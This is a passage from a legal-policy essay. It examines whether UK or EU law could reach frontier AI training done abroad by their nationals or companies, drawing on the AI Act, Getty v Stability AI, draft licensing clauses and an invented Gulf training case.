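On copyright, the Act does set a condition for training outside the EU. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, must respect copyright owners who have reserved the right to refuse the use of their works for data mining. According to recital 106, this applies "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place. The stated reason is that a developer should not gain a competitive advantage in the EU by training in a country with weaker copyright rules.

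The provision makes a suitable copyright policy a condition of offering the model in the EU. A developer that trained in Texas without such a policy can still use the model in the United States, but cannot lawfully offer it in the EU. The provision does not make the copying in Texas a breach of French copyright, and a French photographer probably could not use it to sue in Paris over that copying.

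The same technique could support other conditions on training abroad, such as safety tests during the run. Like the rest of the Act, these conditions would not bind a developer that stays out of the EU market.

### Britain's unwritten frontier AI law

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Before winning the July 2024 general election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech later that month, the government said only that it would seek to establish "appropriate legislation", and it introduced no frontier AI bill in 2024 or 2025. British regulators instead apply existing laws in their own fields, guided by five general principles from a 2023 white paper. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by agreement with their developers.

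The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine and block deals in which someone gains control of a sensitive company or technology. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensor technology to a Chinese company. They could also stop a British developer from selling its model to a foreign buyer. The power depends on a change of control, so it would not normally apply when the developer rents a data centre abroad and trains the model for itself.

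#### Getty Images v Stability AI

A copyright case shows what happens when a British company trains a model abroad and the relevant law has no nationality clause. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion.

UK copyright law covers copying in the UK, so Stability's incorporation in England did not bring training abroad within its reach. Stability said the training had taken place on computers in the United States. In December 2023 the High Court refused to dismiss the training claim early because some evidence suggested otherwise. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had accepted that it could not show that any of the training had taken place in the UK, and it dropped the claim.

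Getty continued with a claim based on the import of the finished model. Importing an article infringes copyright if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that it is an infringing copy. For an article made abroad, the court asks whether making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Section 50 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 uses a similar hypothetical. Getty argued that the test covered Stable Diffusion because training it in London would have involved unlawful copying.

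Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as a model's weights, but held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy. She found that the weights did not store Getty's photographs, so they were not infringing copies, even though Stability's developers had copied photographs to make them. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over its watermarks, which had appeared in some generated images. In December the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the import question.

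A week after the judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached a different result. It held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because users could get the models to reproduce them almost word for word. If British courts found the same of another model, importing it could infringe copyright, no matter where the developer had trained it. Copyright owners would then have a way to challenge some offshore training, but only after someone had brought the model into Britain.

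## Whether a nationality rule could reach offshore AI training

Copyright owners can act only after someone has brought a foreign-trained model into Britain. A nationality rule could apply during training, because it would bind the citizens and companies doing the work. Neither the EU nor Britain has such a rule for AI, and their regulators could not create a general one by themselves.

### What regulators can do without new law

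Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines under the AI Act. It cannot use these powers on a French company that trains in Abu Dhabi and sells only in Asia. The Commission can change the computing threshold at which the strictest duties begin, but only the European Parliament and the Council can change whom the Act binds.

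Britain's AI Security Institute cannot license or stop a training run anywhere, because it is a research body without regulatory powers. A minister's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), describes its role as building an evidence base on the risks. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that the body become independent but stay "technical and non-regulatory". If that recommendation were followed, a licensing system would need a separate regulator.

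British ministers arguably already have part of the necessary power. The Export Control Act 2002 lets them control technical assistance by UK persons abroad on grounds that include national security. So far they have used this power mainly against help with weapons of mass destruction. They could try to extend the controls to help with very large training runs by order, without a new Act. Such an order would suit the case of a British engineer who helps a foreign company, but not that of a British company training its own model abroad, because that company is not assisting anyone else. The Act also protects ordinary scientific communication unless a restriction is necessary, so a broad order would invite a legal challenge.

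Ministers could also sanction a particular foreign developer under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, if doing so served one of the Act's purposes. They would first have to know about the developer and be willing to sanction it as they do Russian banks. Neither power was designed for routine decisions about which companies may train which models, so a permanent system for making those decisions would need new legislation.

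The British government has not decided what that legislation should do. In September 2026 it declined to support a ban on superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. A month later, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

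### A legal basis in the EU

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. Three articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union could support part of a nationality rule, and member states could act through their own criminal law.

| Legal basis | Main use so far | Agreement needed in the Council | Fit with a rule on offshore training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 114, internal market | AI Act | Qualified majority | Weak if nobody offers the model in the EU |
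| Article 207, trade policy | Dual-use regulation | Usually a qualified majority | Good for companies that send technology, services or investment abroad |
| Article 215, sanctions | Russia regulations | Unanimity on the underlying decision | Good once the Council has chosen a target |
| National criminal law | Weapons offences | None | Good for individuals, but each state would normally cover only its own citizens |

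Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws only to improve its internal market, and the Court of Justice enforces that condition. In 2000 it annulled a directive on tobacco advertising, partly because much of the ban did nothing to help trade between member states. A model that a French company trains in Abu Dhabi for Asian customers never enters the EU market, so Article 114 looks like a poor basis for regulating it. The EU could reply that competition suffers if member states each regulate their companies' foreign training differently. That argument would be more convincing if several states had started to do so.

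Article 207 is more promising because it covers trade with non-EU countries, including services and foreign direct investment. The EU could use it to regulate a French company that sends code and engineers to a data centre in the Gulf, or sets up a subsidiary there. The article less clearly covers a Dutch engineer who emigrates and works for a local company, since an employment contract within one foreign country has little to do with EU trade. The Commission suggested in 2016 that dual-use controls, which rest on this article, could cover EU persons abroad, but the Council and the Parliament never tested the idea.

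Sanctions under Article 215 already include a nationality clause. To use them, the Council would have to agree unanimously on a foreign policy decision and then target a country, person or organisation. The target does not always have to be a hostile country. The Council's sanctions on chemical weapons and cyber-attacks list people for what they have done, and it could create a similar list for reckless AI developers. EU citizens would then have to stop certain dealings with anyone on it. But the Council would be punishing named developers rather than examining safety plans and issuing licences, and it might not learn of a dangerous training run until it was over.

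Member states can make an offence apply to their own citizens abroad without any of these articles, as Germany's weapons law does regardless of what the host country permits. But a French offence of this kind would bind a French engineer and not her Dutch colleague. Article 83(2) allows the EU to set minimum criminal rules where they are essential to enforcing a harmonised policy, so the EU could require all member states to create the offence if it first harmonised the underlying rules. The most defensible combination is probably a licensing duty for companies under Article 207, backed by national offences for individuals.

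### An Act of Parliament in Britain

Parliament faces no comparable limit on its powers, but it would have to state clearly that the law applies to UK persons abroad, because British courts otherwise presume that it does not. The drafters could copy section 21 of the sanctions Act, though they might prefer a shorter list of nationals, since the Act's definition includes millions of people from Hong Kong.

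The most detailed British bill on advanced AI deliberately avoids using a nationality rule to reach AI training abroad. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction, drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The law firm notes that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

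ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would punish the development of superintelligence with up to life imprisonment. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. But under clause 38, nobody commits an offence "solely by reason of activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom". An activity counts as carried out in the UK if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there. A company that planned and controlled a Gulf training run from London might therefore commit an offence, but a British engineer who joined an entirely foreign project in the Gulf would not.

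ControlAI intends the ban to lead to an international agreement, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* calls domestic prohibition "a first step". The draft would require the government to seek a worldwide ban and to plan for the possibility that someone abroad is about to build a superintelligent system. Until other countries agreed, however, British citizens could lawfully help them build such a system.

### Three ways to draft the rule

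Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for a British or European nationality rule on AI training. Most plans for stricter AI law apply only within a country's own territory or depend on other governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes risk assessments and advance approval for frontier training runs, to assure a government that nobody is conducting unsafe or secret runs "within its territory". In the United States, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders' office proposes prison terms of up to 20 years for violations, but relies on international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls to prevent development abroad.

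The closest model is a US Senate bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced. It would forbid US persons to research or develop AI in China, or for or with Chinese companies, universities and public bodies. It covers American citizens "wherever located or employed", American companies, and any person or company that they control. Fines could reach $1 million for an individual and $100 million for a company. The bill shows that lawmakers can write a nationality rule for AI work in a few pages. But it would apply to a student's translation program as much as to the largest training run, because its restrictions depend on who benefits from the research, not on how dangerous the research is.

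A safety rule would need a different trigger. The three illustrative drafts below define a "large training run" as one that takes a model past 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. They also assume that Parliament already requires a licence for such runs in Britain, since otherwise the government would be forbidding its citizens to do abroad what anyone may legally do in Britain.

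#### A duty on companies

> A company incorporated in the United Kingdom must not carry out a large training run anywhere in the world without a licence. It must also use its control over any other company to prevent that company from carrying out an unlicensed run.

The second sentence places the duty on the British parent rather than its foreign subsidiary. This keeps the rule within the nationality principle and avoids the American ownership test that Europe objected to in 1982. The EU's Russia sanctions already place a milder, best-efforts duty on parent companies.

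The best argument for regulating companies is in Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They write about American law and do not discuss training abroad. They argue that the rules should depend on the developer, for instance on its annual spending on AI research or computing. A company's total spending is harder to disguise than the size of one training run, and it remains a useful measure if developers find ways to build capable models with less training. The company duty could use a spending test instead of the computing threshold.

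#### A licence for senior posts

> A United Kingdom national must not hold a post, anywhere in the world, with authority to start, direct or stop a large training run, unless the licensing authority has licensed the run or the post.

This draft resembles the EU's ban on its citizens joining the boards of Russian state companies, except that a licence is available. The licensing authority could attach conditions to a licence, such as a duty to report dangerous results. It would have few people to supervise, and many of their names would be public. A company might respond by giving the British head of training a new title and a nominal superior from another country, so the rule has to be based on a person's actual authority.

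#### An offence of assisting an unlicensed run

> A United Kingdom person commits an offence by knowingly giving substantial help to a large training run outside the United Kingdom, if the run would need a licence in the United Kingdom and the licensing authority has not granted one.

The draft borrows a hypothetical test from Britain's weapons offences, under which the court asks whether the foreign developer would have needed a licence if it had carried out the training run domestically. The word "knowingly" protects an engineer whose employer has lied to her about the size of the run. "Substantial" is meant to exclude cleaners and caterers, but it leaves hard cases, such as an electrician who maintains the cooling system.

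### An invented case with 120 staff

Suppose that a British AI company sets up a wholly owned subsidiary in a Gulf state to train a model with 10^26 operations. At the speeds used in the earlier example, that would take 100,000 chips about 29 days. The subsidiary's 120 staff have all moved to the Gulf. Fifteen are British, 20 are EU citizens and the other 85 are neither. Of the eight people in senior posts, two are British and one is French. The training run has no British or EU licence, and the company plans to sell the model only in the Gulf and Asia. Each part of this hypothetical case is plausible.

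| Rule | Whom a British version binds | Whom an EU version binds | Could the run go on without them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on companies | The parent, but none of the staff | Nobody | Not while the parent owns the subsidiary and obeys |
| Licence for senior posts | 2 staff | 1 member of staff | Yes, once the company replaces them |
| Offence of assisting | The parent and up to 15 staff | Up to 20 staff | Probably, but perhaps late or less well |
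| Residence test for staff | Nobody | Nobody | Yes |

The company duty is the only rule in the table likely to stop the training run, although it binds nobody in the data centre. The parent appoints the subsidiary's directors, pays for the chips and probably owns the code. It has offices, bank accounts and managers in London, so a British regulator could fine it or prosecute its directors. Much of this would work without a nationality clause if the managers made their decisions in London. The clause matters if the managers have also moved to the Gulf, because the parent is still a British company.

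Under the licence for senior posts, the company loses at most two managers to a British rule and one to an EU rule, and it could promote their deputies within a day. Granting a licence with reporting conditions might be more useful than refusing one, since it would keep a British manager in post and give the government information it would otherwise lack.

The offence of assisting covers more of the staff. If Britain and the EU both adopted it, it would bind up to 35 of the 120, or 29%. Whether the other 85 could finish the work depends on who the 35 are. A company can replace some of its data engineers, but losing the three people who understand why a run keeps failing could delay the work for months. Before the run, the threat of prosecution may stop specialists from accepting the job, but once the run has started, 29 days is too short for almost any investigation.

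A residence test would bind none of the staff, because all of them have emigrated. But if ten of the 85 still lived in London and the company flew them to the Gulf for the month, a British residence test would cover those ten, whom a nationality rule would miss. A law covering both nationals and residents would then bind 25 people.

### Objections to a nationality rule

#### Replaceable staff and lost talent

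The company in the example could largely avoid a nationality rule by hiring no British or EU citizens. AI researchers come from many countries, and a Gulf employer can pay enough to attract them. Developers are also trying to automate large parts of AI research, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, which would make each engineer easier to replace.

The best evidence comes from computer chips. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from helping Chinese factories make certain advanced chips without a licence. Within days, the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The rule changed behaviour quickly, even at a foreign employer, and without many prosecutions. It did not stop China's chip industry, which continued with other staff. A European rule on AI training would probably have a similar effect, making a training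 run slower and more expensive but not impossible.

The rule could also harm the country that adopts it. Employers might avoid hiring Britons for any senior AI job, and founders might incorporate their companies elsewhere. A high threshold would limit the harm to individuals, since few people work on the largest training runs. The loss of companies would be more serious. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, and Britain has fewer, so losing even one would matter. The government could reduce the incentive to leave by granting licences quickly and accepting safety checks that another competent regulator had already done.

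#### Changing passport or company

A person can escape a nationality rule by giving up the nationality, but Britain lets its citizens do this only if they have another nationality or will soon acquire one. Most of the 15 Britons in the example would have no second nationality, and Gulf states rarely naturalise foreign workers. Renunciation also does not erase an offence already committed.

A few people will nevertheless change nationality. Gerald Yin, the founder of AMEC, a Shanghai company that makes chip equipment, was an American citizen when the 2022 rule took effect, but in 2025 the company's annual report listed him as Chinese. Someone with a fortune and a career tied to one country has much more reason to change nationality than a salaried engineer.

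Companies can leave more easily. The British parent could sell its Gulf subsidiary to a foreign buyer, or its shareholders could put a new foreign company in charge of the whole business. The law could require a company to notify the regulator before transferring a model, a large stock of chips or a training team abroad. Ministers could already block some of these sales under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. They could do little about founders who incorporated in Abu Dhabi from the start.

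#### Evidence and extradition

In the example, the training logs, chip records and staff messages are all in the Gulf, and KBR's case limits what British investigators can demand from the subsidiary. But a new Act could require the British parent to produce records it controls anywhere in the world. The United States took this approach to data in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, after American companies had resisted demands for data stored in foreign data centres, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) recounts. The same work warns that such demands would be especially sensitive for AI, because the records may include valuable model weights.

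Employees may be a better source. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A British equivalent could promise immunity to staff who came forward early. This would be awkward to combine with the offence of assisting, because the best witnesses would themselves have committed it.

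Extradition would usually fail for lack of double criminality, because a Gulf state that has invited the developer is unlikely to have made the training a crime. Prosecutors would have to wait until the engineer came home or travelled to a country with the same offence. Many expatriates do return, and an open arrest warrant is a heavy burden for someone with family in the UK. The government can fine a company without extraditing anyone. This worked in the case of Herbert Smith Freehills' Moscow office, although that firm had reported itself and was willing to pay.

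#### The right to work and the host state's law

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to choose an occupation and to conduct a business. Governments may restrict both if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. A licence requirement for a few senior posts would be fairly easy to defend, but making it a crime for any engineer to work on a project would require much better evidence that the project was dangerous. The European Convention on Human Rights, which applies in Britain, contains no general right to work, but the Strasbourg court has treated sweeping employment bans as an interference with private life.

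Under a nationality rule, two engineers on the same team could also do the same work and live in the same building, yet only the British one would risk prison. Citizens accept this inequality for weapons and sanctions because the conduct is widely condemned or the target is hostile, but they may not accept it for a job that is legal, well paid and openly advertised.

A ban rarely forces anyone to break the host state's law, since an employee can usually comply by resigning. The law should give employees time to resign, because leaving at once could breach an employment contract and might make the training run less safe. Reporting duties are more likely to conflict with the host state's law. If the host state treats the data centre as a national security site, a British manager who sends a safety report to London could be prosecuted for disclosing secrets. The licensing authority would need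 the power to waive the reporting condition, or the British government would have to negotiate an exception for safety information.

#### Deciding what to forbid

The most serious difficulty is that governments have not agreed on what an AI developer must not do. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons, and nearly every state has banned them, so a British chemist who makes nerve agent abroad cannot plausibly claim not to have known it was banned. No comparable definition exists for prohibited AI training, and the available thresholds differ widely.

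*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The EU permits much larger runs but attaches duties to models above 10^25. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have applied from 10^26. The draft treaty would therefore forbid a run of 5 × 10^24 operations, which falls below the EU and Californian thresholds. ControlAI's bill instead defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the armed forces, the police and other authorities. This definition is closer to the actual danger, but an employee would find it hard to judge whether a system meets it before the system exists.

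Even a numerical threshold can be disputed, and a criminal court needs clear answers before it sends anyone to prison. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing used to generate training data, or work repeated after a failed run. They also point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger models in coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

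Official notifications, which Germany uses for technical assistance, could partly solve this problem. An AI regulator could likewise notify British staff that a particular run required a licence, and only those who carried on without one would commit an offence. This would be fair to the employees, but the rule would not cover runs that the regulator had not discovered.

### Market access and harmful effects

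In the invented case, the EU AI Act would not apply because the company sells only in the Gulf and Asia. If it began selling access in Germany, the Act would cover the model at once, regardless of how many staff were EU citizens. A market-access rule therefore controls the whole company, while an EU nationality rule would control only the 20 staff who are EU citizens.

*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that in every domestic AI regime it considers, the regulator has no authority outside its territory and misses foreign providers that do not sell there. The first part of that claim is too strong, since states may regulate their own nationals abroad, but it describes existing AI laws well. The AI Act's rule on the output of foreign systems narrows this gap only a little. The Act's stated reason for the rule is to prevent circumvention, as quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how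 companies avoid AI rules.

The leverage that comes from market access also depends on the size of the market. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that only a handful of states, or "regulatory oligarchs", are powerful enough to enforce their digital rules abroad. They advise other countries to influence developers by working together on international standards. The EU is probably one of the oligarchs, but Britain alone may not be, and a developer that disliked British rules could lose less money by giving up British customers than European ones.

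An effects-based rule would apply if a foreign model threatened serious harm in Britain. It could cover the Gulf subsidiary and all 120 of its staff, even if nobody sold the model in Britain. But its legal basis is less secure, because Nagel's test requires effects that are direct, foreseeable and substantial. A developer could argue that a half-trained model has harmed nobody, that any future harm depends on what someone else does with it, and that experts disagree about how likely that is. The host state might also see the rule as a claim to supervise its entire AI industry.

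#### The Oxford group's emergency backstop

*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) recommends using the effects principle sparingly. The report came from a meeting of experts that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held while the government was still preparing the bill. It accepts that the law must cover foreign companies, because developers are scattered around the world and models cross borders easily, but it warns Britain not to go too far in asserting its power abroad.

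They would have Britain rely on credible safety assurances from foreign regulators where it can, so a developer that had passed a sound evaluation in one country would not have to repeat it in another. Good domestic law could also influence foreign companies by example, or because they want to do business in Britain, which the group calls a "London Effect". In emergencies, the government would keep the power to act directly against companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK.

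This restraint has practical advantages. Britain needs a local regulator to inspect a data centre in the Gulf, and the host government is more likely to share what it finds if Britain recognises its work than if Britain prosecutes its engineers. The approach is weakest where the host has no credible regulator or has attracted the developer by promising not to regulate. The emergency clause is meant for that situation, but while it gives ministers legal authority over the foreign company, it doesn't give them a way to switch off its chips.

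A nationality clause could make the backstop in ControlAI's draft more effective. The backstop lets a minister order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months if a model's abilities approach a level that threatens British security, even if the developer has broken no rule. Disobeying is an offence, but clause 38 limits it to activities in the UK. If Parliament extended that offence to UK persons abroad, ministers could order the British parent in the invented case to halt its subsidiary's run, and order the 15 British staff to stop work. Everyone else could train models abroad without a licence until such an emergency arose. This would be much narrower than any of the three drafts. It would also answer the complaint that people cannot know what is forbidden, because each would receive a specific order. It would work only if ministers learned of the danger in time.

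### The best case for reaching nationals

A nationality rule becomes more useful as more countries adopt it. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025) predicts that governments will have to choose between letting companies shop for lenient rules and creating a patchwork of conflicting ones, which may push countries with similar interests to form clubs. If Britain and the EU adopted the same offence of assisting, it would bind up to 35 of the 120 staff in the example. If 45 of the others came from countries that joined later, the total would rise to 80, or two-thirds. Because assisting would be a crime in every member country, it would also meet the double criminality requirement for extradition, so an engineer would risk arrest in any of them.

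The draft treaty on superintelligence could provide the framework for a nationality rule. Its first article obliges each party to prevent dangerous development "within their borders and jurisdictions". Article IV of an earlier version, *If Anyone Builds It*, covers training and likewise refers to any entity within a party's "jurisdiction". Both phrases leave open whether a party must control its citizens abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this doubt by expressly mentioning nationals. A similar sentence in an AI treaty would remove much of the diplomatic difficulty, at least between the parties.

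The strongest argument for using nationality today is that it can reach the companies that run data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a government can use the nationality principle to regulate its own country's operators wherever their data centres are. An operator can keep records of who uses its chips, check a developer's claims and cut off a customer that breaks the rules. Developers would also find it harder to replace 100,000 chips than 15 engineers.

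Richardson and colleagues compiled a list of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States from public sources up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56%. The figures are rough, because investment is an imperfect measure of computing power and projects worth more than a third of the total had no identified operator. Richardson and colleagues also caution that a legal claim over a data centre does not guarantee control of it, which depends on the operator's cooperation and on the host state.

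On these figures, the United States is much better placed than Europe to reach offshore training through a rule for its own operators. Companies from neither the host country, the United States nor China operated 12% of the projects but accounted for a negligible share of the investment, and British and EU companies abroad were only part of that group. A British or EU rule for operators would therefore have covered very little computing power abroad in 2024. For an offshore training run in an American-operated data centre, the UK and EU would gain more from an agreement with the United States than from a law for their own operators.
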